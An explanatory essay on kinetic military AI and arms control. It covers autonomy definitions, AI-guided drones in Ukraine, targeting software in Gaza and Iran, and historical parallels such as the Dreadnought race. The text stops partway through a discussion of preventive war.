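# Kinetic Military AI and Arms Control: What Earlier Technological Shocks to the Strategic Balance Suggest

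## What kinetic military AI, military revolutions and arms control are

Kinetic military AI is artificial intelligence that selects, guides or releases physical force. Soldiers use "kinetic" for bombs, bullets and missiles, and "non-kinetic" for actions such as jamming a radar. An older version of the US Department of Defense's rules on autonomous weapons, for example, lists electronic attack as a form of "non-kinetic force". The term "kinetic military AI" covers drones that steer themselves into a target and software that picks out buildings to bomb, but not AI for propaganda, cyber operations or administration.

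Limits on such systems would be a form of arms control, which means any restraint between states, agreed or tacit, on developing, making, spreading, deploying or using a weapon. Medieval popes banned the crossbow, but arms control became frequent only once industry began to produce new weapons faster than armies could learn to use them. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) lists European agreements in 1868, 1899, 1907, 1922, 1930 and 1936, on bullets, gas, aircraft, submarines and warships. Some of these held, while others collapsed within months of a war starting. The agreements are relevant again because many officials and analysts now describe military AI as a shock on the scale of those industrial weapons.

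### What falls inside the term and what does not

"AI" is too broad a term to base a rule on. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody should criticise or regulate military AI as a single category, because the label covers systems with very little in common. Three of the systems it surveys help to define the boundary of kinetic military AI.

A small attack drone is the simplest example. A pilot steers it over a video link, which jamming, hills or distance can cut in the last seconds before impact. Ukrainian manufacturers therefore sell modules for "last mile" autonomy. In a typical design, the pilot marks a target on the screen, and the software keeps the target in view and flies the drone into it, even if the link is lost. One firm, TAF Drones, advertises that its module can handle lost communications, electronic warfare and moving targets.

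Target-nomination software does not control a weapon, but it counts as kinetic military AI because it proposes whom or what to strike. Lavender, a system of the Israel Defense Forces, is essentially a database of people. It combines patterns of phone calls, messaging records, social media connections and frequent changes of address into a risk score for each person, and those with the highest scores become candidates for lethal attack. Most of what is public about Lavender comes from Israeli intelligence analysts who spoke to reporters. A companion system, Gospel, does similar work for buildings, bridges and tunnels. Israel maintains that a human operator must approve any strike, and has likened the software to a glorified Excel sheet. Wood and colleagues worry that a commander who sees a ranked list may accept it without much thought, which would make human approval a weaker safeguard than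 it sounds.

A model that predicts when an aircraft part will fail is not kinetic military AI, because none of its outputs selects, guides or releases force. It uses engine temperatures, airframe loads, weather exposure and old repair logs to recommend which parts to replace and when. Even so, it may well affect who wins a battle, since an air force with more jets ready to fly has an advantage.

The same technique can be used in all three cases. An image-recognition network that finds cracks in turbine blades works much like one that finds tanks, and only the way a military uses the output separates them. Some systems therefore fall in a grey zone. Palantir's MetaConstellation, a platform that fuses data from satellites, radars and social media, is an intelligence tool when it shows analysts where vehicles are, but it is no longer only that when they use it to choose which vehicles to hit.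 *The Path of Most Resistance* (Dumbacher, 2025) draws a similar line. It lists AI itself as a non-kinetic information technology, but lists "autonomy" in weapons with aviation and nuclear fission as kinetic technologies, which have historically drawn stronger controls.

States could not sensibly ban AI itself. It is dual use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications, and private companies develop most of it. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, compare a rule of "no AI" to a nineteenth-century pledge of "no industrialization". Nobody could have said whether such a pledge covered a civilian railway that carried troops. But states of that period did write rules for particular products of industry, such as the exploding bullet. Governments could do the same for particular uses of AI if they can specify which ones.

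### Degrees of human involvement

Most proposals for a rule turn on what a human still does. The standard vocabulary comes from US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012 and which the department revised in January 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) sets out its three categories:

- **Human in the loop.** The weapon engages only the targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The directive's word for this is semi-autonomous. Many guided missiles work this way: a person picks the target and the missile finds its own way there.
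- **Human on the loop.** The weapon selects and engages targets by itself, but an operator watches and can stop it.
- **Human out of the loop.** Once activated, the weapon can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator".

The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that the US Navy has carried on its ships since 1980, can move between categories. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) describes how a sailor normally controls the gun directly but switches it to an automatic mode when more missiles or aircraft approach than a person can track. In that mode, the gun fires at incoming threats faster than any human could.

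The last-mile drone is just as hard to classify. It is semi-autonomous if the pilot marked the tank before the link went dead, and autonomous if the software searches for a tank by itself after losing the signal. An inspector who took both kinds apart might find the same camera and chip. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, gives a harder example. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the formation has scattered by the time the swarm arrives. The directive does not settle whether the drones may now hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, or who is responsible if they hit something else.

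The terms "autonomous weapon" and "kinetic military AI" only partly overlap. Lavender is kinetic military AI, but it is not an autonomous weapon as long as a person approves each strike. The Phalanx in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon that predates modern machine learning by decades. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) covers only the overlap, autonomous weapons that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions, on the ground that these carry new risks, such as poor reliability in unfamiliar surroundings.

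Writers also define "autonomous" more or less strictly, which explains some apparent contradictions. Wood and colleagues state that autonomous weapons, such as the Israeli Harpy, which homes on radar emissions, have existed for decades. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, states that nobody has yet fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a machine that receives a goal and works out the route, target and method of attack. Both statements can be true, although *Defining Autonomy* departs from its own standard a few pages later when it describes Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems" in Ukraine. The directive's less demanding definition, the ability to select and engage targets without further intervention, is more useful for arms control because it depends on the human's role rather than the machine's sophistication.

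American policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, explains that a commander who authorises a mission and an operator who launches a missile have both exercised judgment, even if the missile then finds its target by computer vision and nobody can call it back. The Congressional Research Service (2026) likewise reads the rule as meaning that a human assesses the situation and decides to deploy the weapon, which may then act alone. The exception is nuclear weapons, for which US policy did adopt the phrase "in the loop". Campaigners for a ban prefer "meaningful human control", but American officials have resisted that wording because, they argue, many ordinary precision weapons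 would fail it.

"Appropriate" is deliberately vague. The US government has said that the right level depends on the weapon, the setting and the type of war. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved draft legislation that would make the word more specific. The draft requires systems to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or terminate, and record how they select targets. In the same month, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. CSIS wants the update to cover software as well as drones and munitions, so that a program that assigns targets to hundreds of drones would itself count as an autonomous weapon. There is no internationally agreed definition of an autonomous weapon.

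### Military revolutions and the strategic balance

A military revolution is a change in technology, doctrine and organisation that makes the old way of fighting uncompetitive. All three parts matter. Several armies had tanks, radios and aircraft in 1940, and Germany's advantage over France that spring came in good part from how it combined them.

The strategic balance is the distribution between rival states of the military power to win or deter a war. It can shift without a military revolution, for instance when one navy builds more ships of a familiar type. A revolution can leave the balance roughly unchanged if both rivals adopt the new methods at the same pace, but it is dangerous when one side masters them first.

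Those who make the boldest claims about military AI assert that combination. CSIS predicts that the first country with software able to direct whole fleets of unmanned systems will gain a lead comparable to the one the first nuclear weapon conferred, which it describes as lasting a generation. It makes this forecast in a paper urging the United States to build such software, and gives no measure of how large the advantage would be. Lamberth and Scharre instead compare AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, which spread widely and changed nearly every weapon without being weapons themselves. The two comparisons suggest different prospects for restraint. Powerful states have often tried to suppress weapons that threatened to upset the balance of power, but the legal scholar Sean Watts, whose work Scharre and Lamberth summarise, found that they rarely succeed.

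### Where and in what form states restrain a weapon

States can intervene at any stage of a weapon's life. Scharre and Lamberth lay out these stages in sequence, and the table below adds one treaty for each.

| Stage | What the parties restrict | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access to the technology | The spread of materials and know-how for a weapon | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 |
| Development | Turning available science into a weapon | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 |
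| Production | Making and stockpiling the weapon | Anti-personnel mine ban, 1997 |
| Numbers | How many each party may own | Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 |
| Deployment | Where a party may place the weapon | Seabed Treaty, 1971 (no nuclear weapons on the ocean floor) |
| Use | Whether, or against whom, a party may fire it | Geneva Gas Protocol, 1925 |

Real treaties often span several rows. The mine ban forbids development, production, stockpiling and use, while the Geneva Gas Protocol forbade only use and left its parties free to stockpile gas. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers prohibits the use of lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, but does not limit how powerful a laser may be. It is a protocol to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. The CCW's parties decide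 by consensus.

For kinetic military AI, some rows are more promising than others. Lamberth and Scharre think it is unlikely that anyone could "bottle up" such a widely available technology, though they do consider limits on computing hardware. A cap on numbers makes sense for drones, but makes very little sense for a program that an army can copy at no cost. That leaves rules on deployment and use, such as requiring a human to approve each attack on a person before a machine carries it out.

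The legal form is a separate choice. A treaty binds the states that join it, while customary law can also bind states that signed nothing. A practice becomes customary law, or "general practice accepted as law", once governments have followed it consistently and regard it as obligatory. International lawyers widely consider the ban on using chemical weapons to be customary law. A non-binding pledge creates expectations but no legal duty. One example is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the US State Department issued in November 2023. A year later, 58 states had endorsed it.

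In tacit restraint, each side holds back without a written agreement because it expects the other to do the same. Scharre and Lamberth cite the United States and the Soviet Union, which refrained from pursuing neutron bombs (nuclear weapons that kill mainly by radiation) and anti-satellite weapons. Such restraint is hard to prove because a government that holds back for fear of its rival's response looks the same from outside as one that never much wanted the weapon.

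Confidence-building measures are meant to make accidental war less likely without reducing arsenals. They include hotlines, advance notice of military exercises, and rules of conduct for ships that meet at sea.

Scharre and Lamberth conclude from their survey of cases that legal status has little or no bearing on whether restraint holds, and that states hold back during a war because they fear the enemy will answer in kind. Their survey therefore gives little support for ranking these forms of arms control by strength, with treaties on top.

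The effect of timing is harder to judge. Tech Policy Press' *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* argues that governance often follows the perception of extreme risk, as with nuclear arms. Yet fear tends to peak after a weapon has shown what it can do, and by then armies have bought it, trained with it and come to depend on it. Lamberth and Scharre note that a ban can be easier before that point. But the drafters of an early ban must guess how the weapon will develop, and governments hesitate to give up something whose value they do not yet know. States faced this problem with battleships, poison gas, aircraft, submarines, nuclear weapons, landmines and blinding lasers, at different moments and with very different stakes. For each weapon, the question is when restraint came and what form it took.

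## What AI has changed on the battlefield so far

Comparing military AI with the battleship or the aircraft makes sense only if AI has changed war on a similar scale. A common yardstick comes from *Cavalry to Computer*, a 1994 article in The National Interest by the American defence analyst Andrew Krepinevich, who counted as many as ten military revolutions since the fourteenth century. He argued that each required four elements: a new technology, weapon systems built on it, new ways of operating, and changed organisations. Together they produce a jump in fighting power that is "often an order of magnitude or greater" (at least tenfold).

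The elements can arrive far apart in time. Cannon appeared in significant numbers on European battlefields around the 1320s, but gunners could not regularly force a besieged city to surrender until almost a century later, when they had longer barrels, cheaper iron and stronger powder. Armies have used modern AI in combat for only a few years, so any verdict in 2026 is provisional.

### Drones in Ukraine, with and without AI

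Travis Metz, who leads the Pentagon's drone-buying programme, estimates that Ukraine will build 6 to 7 million small attack drones in 2026, or about 500,000 a month. His programme, with $1.1 billion, will have ordered slightly fewer than 200,000 by February 2027. NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible* (2026) gives both figures, along with a claim by Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, that drones now cause about 95 per cent of Russian losses along the front line. Fedorov is an advocate of drone warfare, so his number deserves some caution, but evidence from the other side is similar. In 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, relayed data from one medical facility near the city of Pokrovsk, where small attack drones striking along the roads caused 70 per cent of injuries.

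Most of these machines are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by video. At the last good count, very few of them used AI. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025, reports that Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, equal to about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million drones of all kinds the country built that year. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team behind the first US policy on autonomous weapons, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that the drones in Ukraine were still remotely controlled "for the most part". The casualty figures are therefore evidence about the effects of cheap, remotely controlled drones and provide little evidence about AI.

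The AI that armies use at scale is "last mile" guidance, which takes over from the pilot just before impact. CSIS interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and drone makers and put the success rate of strikes at 10 to 20 per cent under manual control and 70 to 80 per cent with autonomous navigation. It also found that units with the new guidance often use one or two drones on a target instead of eight or nine, which is about what those success rates imply. The guidance also cuts training to between half an hour and a day, which matters a great deal because skilled pilots have become prime targets.

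There are reasons to discount the hit rates somewhat. CSIS counts a strike as a "success" if the drone lands within a "reasonable radius", rather than on a chosen point of the vehicle. The Kyiv Independent reported a nearly identical improvement, from 20 to 80 per cent, but the figure came from the head of a company that sells the guidance and covered only one brigade. A Ukrainian pilot named Bohdan, whose unit had tried AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press in September 2025 that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and worked poorly against a vehicle driving over rough ground. Even if the hit rates are accurate, AI played a small part in the war of 2024. If every drone built that year had flown, and each type had hit at the midpoint of its CSIS range, the AI-enhanced drones would have made about 7,500 hits and the rest about 300,000.

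Russia solved much of the jamming problem without AI. Its engineers attached a spool of optical fibre to the drone, so the pilot's commands travel through the cable and there is no radio signal to jam. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Committee, told Euromaidan Press that this had proved far more effective than the AI approach. But the fibre limits the drone's range, and every drone still needs a pilot.

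| Type of control | Who picks the target | Who steers at the end | Can jamming break control? | Use by mid-2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radio link | Pilot | Pilot | Yes | Mass use |
| Fibre-optic cable | Pilot | Pilot | No | Mass use |
| Last-mile guidance | Pilot | Software | Only before the pilot locks on | At scale |
| Self-targeting | Software, within limits a human sets | Software | No | Tests and scattered strikes |

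### Drones that pick their own targets

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone flew at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) reports that, according to Ukrainian investigators, a human operator had programmed the drone to fly to that station. Once it was close, software on an Nvidia minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars picked the exact object to strike, most likely a propane tank.

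The evidence is fairly good. According to Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026), the drones in the attack had cameras but no antennas, and the group of about six sent out no radio signals. The computer was not encrypted, so the investigators could read which kinds of object the software would recognise and attack. The investigators work for one side in the war, but Nvidia confirmed from photographs that it made the modules. However, the photographs show two other drones, not the one that killed the three civilians.

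It is less clear than the headlines suggest whether this was an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition. If the target was the petrol station, a human selected it and the software only chose an aim point, but if the target was the tank, the software selected it. A treaty would have to define which of these counts as the target.

Ukraine has been moving in the same direction. Fedorov has said that Ukrainian forces are testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. An older and weaker claim is that in mid-2024, in the town of Chasiv Yar, ten drones supposedly cut their links, searched for Russian soldiers and killed them. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) traces this claim to a single drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, and notes that Kyiv has not confirmed it. Officially, Ukraine does not field weapons that select and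 engage targets without a human.

Several newer models come close to that line. The Bumblebee, made by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat, locks on to a target and can work with or without a pilot, even under jamming, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) ("Development can no longer be stopped"). Another drone, the Hornet, hunts supply convoys far behind Russian lines. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War says its partial AI guidance lets it select a target independently, in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026). Of 13 strike videos journalists examined, nine showed attacks more than 80 kilometres from the front. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, expects Russia to extend AI from the Molniya to the much larger Shahed, according to NV's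 *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026).

Sources disagree about whether Ukraine routinely uses drone swarms. *Drone Swarms Go to War* describes Ukrainian squads of drones that decide among themselves which one attacks first and when, and calls them a "battlefield staple", although its subtitle refers to experiments. CSIS found only small-scale trials in early 2025, and in October 2025 Scharre said that the drones were not really cooperating in any way. The practice may have grown since, but such a fast move from trials to routine use would probably have left more evidence.

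### Target selection in Gaza and Iran

Software that proposes targets has spread further than software that steers weapons, and most of the evidence comes from the fighting in Gaza and Iran. Critics of Lavender, the Israeli database that scores people as suspected militants, most often quote its 10 per cent "false positive rate", which Israeli forces largely ignored, according to Responsible Statecraft. Accounts of Lavender seem to use the phrase to mean that about one in ten people on the list did not belong there. In statistics it usually means the share of innocent people whom a system wrongly flags, which in Gaza, with some two million inhabitants, would be around 200,000 people. Even one in ten is a very high error rate for a list of people to kill, and it does not include bystanders killed in strikes on correctly identified targets.

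The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is much larger and better documented. American planners relied on the Maven Smart System, a Palantir product that combines intelligence feeds. Senior officials said it identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons for them (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). According to the Air Force Times, Maven includes Anthropic's language model Claude, which ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said AI turned work of hours or days into seconds. He also insisted that a human always makes the final decision (quoted in Harding, 2026, *AI at war in Iran*).

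US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many officers work in parallel, though, and planners had presumably prepared much of that day's list in advance. Harding counts 5,500 strikes in the first 11 days, and US Central Command's total, reproduced by Vision of Humanity, had passed 13,000 targets by 9 April. The daily rate therefore fell by more than half after the opening day.

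The software could have supplied far more targets. An opinion article on the Kurdish news site Rudaw cites a *Washington Post* report that Maven could process 5,000 targets a day with language models, up from fewer than 100 before AI. It also repeats a comparison by Palantir's chief technology officer, who was promoting his own product. He said that targeting a thousand sites for the 2003 invasion of Iraq took 50 to 100 analysts six months, and that one person did the equivalent in 2026. If these numbers are even roughly right, finding targets no longer limited the campaign.

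By July Cooper was telling Washington that the target list "had been mostly exhausted". *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that nearly nine months into the war, Iran was still striking American forces in the region and tanker traffic through the Strait of Hormuz remained largely blocked. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The war shows that even a long list of targets is not a plan for winning, but it does not show that the software failed at its task.

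The worst known error came on the first day, when an American missile hit a girls' school in the southern city of Minab. Counts of the dead range from 156 to more than 170, most of them children. Preliminary findings attributed the error to coordinates from old intelligence that did not show the school. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late November.

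Observers disagree about how much of this to blame on AI. GZERO Media warns that AI now gets blamed even when there is no evidence that anyone used it. Stale records would have misled a human analyst too, and in 1988 an overwhelmed American warship crew shot down an Iranian airliner without any AI, killing 290 people. A more plausible criticism is that speed removed the chance to notice the mistake. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI that copies existing procedures will repeat them faster. Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), expanded its use of AI to check intelligence.

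Earlier cases give no sign that AI made strikes safer. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined Somalia, where US forces introduced Maven's image recognition in December 2017, and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. The comparison is rough because the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used the software. Shabibi also describes a 2019 raid in Syria in which Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home, a claim the US military rejected. If his account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle but could not identify the people in it.

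### How much of Krepinevich's test AI passes

The technology exists and is cheap. Ukrainian firms train small models on small datasets, often with open-source software, and run them on inexpensive chips. Weapon systems built on it are also in use, but unevenly. Maven was central to a major air campaign, while AI-guided drones were still a small share of Ukraine's fleet at the last count.

New kinds of operations are harder to credit to AI. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, Ukraine attacked Russian positions with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. This was a new kind of assault, but human operators controlled every machine remotely. Drones have also created "kill zones" along the front, and Petrov (2026) reports in *Ukrainian Defence Minister outlines UAV interception gains and capability shortfalls* that older artillery shells lack the range to be fired from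 outside them. These zones, too, are mostly a result of remote control. In Iran, the US fought a familiar kind of air campaign at a faster pace.

Armed forces have begun to reorganise. Ukraine made its Unmanned Systems Forces a separate branch of the military in 2024, and Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, said at the event published as *Adapting Under Fire* (2026) that the country was changing its tactics and doctrine "almost in real time". The Pentagon has made Maven an official programme and told every service to adopt it by September 2026, according to the website Developments Today. These changes leave the basic structure of an army intact. Scharre points out that squads, platoons and battalions exist because no human can give orders to 10,000 soldiers at once. Software that coordinated thousands of drones would remove that reason, but he expects the shift to take decades.

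Krepinevich's standard is a tenfold gain in military effectiveness. On CSIS's figures, last-mile guidance raises a drone's success rate roughly four- to eightfold. Maven's rise from under 100 targets a day to 5,000 is at least fiftyfold, but it measures targets processed rather than military effectiveness. On current evidence, the cheap remote-controlled drone is the strongest candidate for a military revolution. AI has so far improved that drone and sped up air campaigns.

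### Whether technology decides battles at all

Some scholars would doubt even the claim for drones. Stephen Biddle argues in *Military Power* that doctrine and tactics affect the outcome of battles far more than technological advantages do. An army that spreads out, hides and coordinates its arms can survive weapons that would destroy one standing in the open. The historian Trevor Dupuy argues that the enemy usually finds a counter faster and more cheaply than the inventor developed the weapon. A Hoover Institution essay sets out both views and cites Dupuy's comparison of two invasions of Russia. Napoleon's army advanced about 14 kilometres a day towards Moscow in 1812, and Hitler's armoured forces managed 10 in 1941.

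In Ukraine, jamming made radio-controlled drones less effective, and drones controlled through fibre-optic cable then reduced the value of jamming. *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) reports that Ukraine now shoots down 55 per cent of Russia's new jet-powered drones. The front barely moves, which Scharre attributes partly to drones, because an army gathering for an assault is spotted and attacked before it can start.

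But a static front is weak evidence that little has changed. The machine gun also froze a front, and it clearly changed war. Drones seem to have left soldiers hardly able to move in daylight and put vehicles on supply roads at risk far to the rear, and advance rates don't capture these changes. Drones also make Biddle's remedy of dispersal and concealment harder to apply. It protects troops when each shell is expensive relative to a single hidden soldier, but a country that builds 500,000 drones a month can afford to target soldiers one at a time.

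Large numbers of cheap weapons can also defeat expensive fleets. Scharre notes that Ukraine spent a few tens of millions of dollars on explosive drone boats and sank or damaged Russian warships worth hundreds of millions, which largely neutralised the Black Sea Fleet. Human pilots steered those boats, so the case shows what low-cost weapons can do even without autonomy.

Machine speed is the part of the reply that does depend on AI, and it is strongest in defence. A Ukrainian interceptor that destroyed a Shahed over Kharkiv region automated 95 per cent of the engagement and needed one click from its operator, according to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026). Ukraine's deputy defence minister Yuriy Myronenko said in the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* that a fully autonomous interceptor did not exist yet but was close. Dupuy's point about quick counters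 also applies to remotely controlled drones, which can be jammed. The demand for drones that keep flying without a signal is a main reason why Ukraine and Russia are automating. Each round of countermeasures may therefore bring more autonomy into use, even if neither side gains ground.

### Whether this is an arms race

The BBC's title uses a phrase that officials and campaigners have repeated since at least 2015. Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) tests it against the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race, in which two or more rivals of comparable strength increase their military spending abnormally fast because of each other. Such spending normally grows by 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation. In an arms race, growth exceeds 10 per cent and may reach 25, as in the Anglo-German naval rivalry before 1914.

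AI spending does not come near Wallace's threshold. One estimate put US defence spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the budget. In October 2025 Scharre put the share at roughly 1 per cent and described the rivalry with China as an "adoption competition", won by the military that learns best how to use the technology. His argument has a gap, since Wallace's threshold concerns growth and a small budget line can grow very fast. But at 1 per cent of the budget, even doubling AI spending in one year would add only one percentage point to overall defence spending growth. Scharre's estimate also predates the war in Iran and the "AI-first" strategy that the US defence secretary announced in January 2026, so the share may well be higher now.

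Drone budgets are growing more visibly. Zoria reports that, according to President Volodymyr Zelenskyy, internal Russian documents show Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027. Russia is at war, and most of the money would presumably go to airframes, engines and explosives, so the figure is little evidence about a peacetime race in AI.

Scharre prefers to call the situation a "security dilemma", in which the steps one state takes to feel safer make its rivals less safe, so they respond in kind. He thinks the danger lies in speed. If one side lets machines decide faster, the other may feel forced to follow, even if the machines decide badly. Rushed development is a second risk. Under schedule pressure, the team behind the American V-22 aircraft ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard. That hazard later caused a crash that killed 19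 service members. Neither problem would show up in a defence budget, and a limit on spending would not prevent them. For example, a commander can cut the time for reviewing a target from an hour to a minute without spending anything.

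## How a new weapon shifts the balance of power and raises the risk of war

The Anglo-German naval race before 1914, Scharre's example of a true arms race, sped up after Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, which joined the Royal Navy in December 1906. Dreadnought carried ten heavy guns and its steam turbines drove it at 21 knots, while earlier battleships carried four heavy guns and a mixture of lighter ones, and made about 18 knots. Its speed let its captain choose the distance of a fight, and at that distance its guns could hit about as hard as those of two older ships. Navies soon divided all battleships into dreadnoughts and "pre-dreadnoughts".

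### The Dreadnought race

Britain had the most to lose because it owned more of the older battleships than any other country. Even in August 1914 it had about 40 pre-dreadnoughts to Germany's 22, but that lead now counted for much less. Britain had started with only one dreadnought to Germany's none, and Germany could hope to match a handful of new ships even though it could not hope to match 40 battleships.

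Admiral John Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy, pressed ahead with Dreadnought because he expected other countries to build such ships anyway. The US Congress had authorised two in 1905, and Japan was designing one. If Fisher was right, the race would have restarted even without Dreadnought, and building it determined only when that happened and who had the head start.

Germany laid down its first four dreadnoughts in 1907, and in 1908 its parliament approved a rate of four large ships a year. The table counts dreadnoughts and battlecruisers, which had equally heavy guns but were faster and had thinner armour.

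| In service | Britain | Germany |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 1906 | 1 | 0 |
| October 1909 | 7 | 1 |
| Early April 1912 | 15 | 9 |
| 1 August 1914 | 29 | 17 |

Britain stayed ahead, but only by ordering eight of these ships in 1909 instead of the four it had planned. Ministers warned Parliament that year that Germany might have 17 by the spring of 1912, nearly double the number it actually had. The alarm arose partly because Germany had secretly promised contracts for two ships before its parliament voted the money.

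In February 1912 Richard Haldane, the British war minister, went to Berlin to try to slow the naval arms race. Germany was preparing a new navy law that would add three battleships and keep more of the fleet ready for action. German leaders would slow the programme only if Britain promised to stay neutral in any war that Germany had not started. The British feared that this would leave France to fight alone, so they offered only a promise not to join an unprovoked attack on Germany. The talks failed and the law passed. Winston Churchill, Britain's navy minister, then proposed a "naval holiday", a year in which neither side would start a new battleship, and Germany turned that down too. Both governments could count ships well enough to write a deal, but they could not agree on what Britain would promise in return.

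This race pushed Britain closer to France and Russia, and it produced at least one proposal for a preventive attack. Fisher suggested to King Edward VII that the navy should "Copenhagen" the German fleet, meaning destroy it in harbour without warning. The term referred to Britain's attack on Copenhagen in 1807 to seize the Danish fleet. The king thought he was mad, and no government took up the idea. It would be a stretch to say that the race caused the First World War, since by 1912 Germany was losing it and shifting money to its army, and the crisis of 1914 began in the Balkans.

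### How long a lead lasts

Britain had the only dreadnoughts in Europe for less than three years. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official cited earlier on American autonomous-weapons policy, offered a general explanation of such gaps in his 2010 book, *The Diffusion of Military Power*. Under his "adoption-capacity theory", the spread of a military innovation depends on its financial cost and on the organisational change it requires. The financial cost reflects the price of each unit and whether civilian industry already makes the underlying technology. The organisational change is how far a military must alter its training, careers and doctrine to use the innovation well. This is easier for young organisations that experiment a lot and define their task broadly than for old ones that define it narrowly.

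When money is the main obstacle, anyone rich enough can copy the leader. Dreadnoughts were very expensive, but a navy that already ran battleships could easily add them. Brazil bought one from a British shipyard and had it in service by January 1910, before France, Italy or Russia had any. Nuclear weapons were also very expensive but fairly easy to fit into an existing air force, and the American monopoly lasted four years. Aircraft carriers required both money and a new kind of navy. Britain pioneered them, but the United States and Japan built the organisations that made them decisive, and few other countries have operated a large carrier force. Suicide bombing costs almost nothing, yet it spread mainly among newer militant groups, while older ones with settled methods, such as the IRA, did not adopt it.

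The theory implies that a lead in military AI will last longer for some products than for others. A last-mile guidance module uses cheap commercial chips and requires little change in the unit that flies it, so a lead should last months rather than years. Russia and Ukraine have followed each other closely in adopting such modules. Software that directs a whole force would require new units, new commanders and new habits of trust, so a lead could last much longer. CSIS's forecast of a generation-long advantage is therefore plausible only if the leader also reorganises its forces and its rivals cannot, even if they copy the software.

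Horowitz similarly argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that leading in the technology itself is "less than half the battle". He cites the American Civil War. Breech-loading and repeating rifles were mature when it began, but leading Union generals preferred the muzzle-loaders they knew, which probably hurt their army's performance. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), quotes Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, on the same difficulty of adopting technology. He told them that a feast is no use to someone whose "jaw is wired shut".

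China may have an advantage in undersea weapons that depends little on better algorithms. Horowitz (2026), in *China's Undersea Strategy*, told a US congressional commission that over 10 to 15 years China and the United States will probably try to turn the same technologies into undersea weapons. He thinks China could easily field them first, because its shipyards have more capacity and its navy is more willing to deploy imperfect systems. China is already testing two uncrewed submarine designs about 40 metres long, while the largest American one is 26 metres.

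The theory has a weakness as a forecasting tool, because it is much easier to see that an organisation was too rigid after it has failed to adapt than before. Governments that watch a rival adopt a new weapon therefore have to guess how far behind they will fall, and how soon.

### Why a declining state might attack first

A state that expects to fall behind a rival may prefer to fight while it is still strong. War destroys things the two sides could have shared, so both could do better with a deal. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon argues that they fail to reach one because the rising state cannot bind itself to be generous later, when it will no longer need to be.

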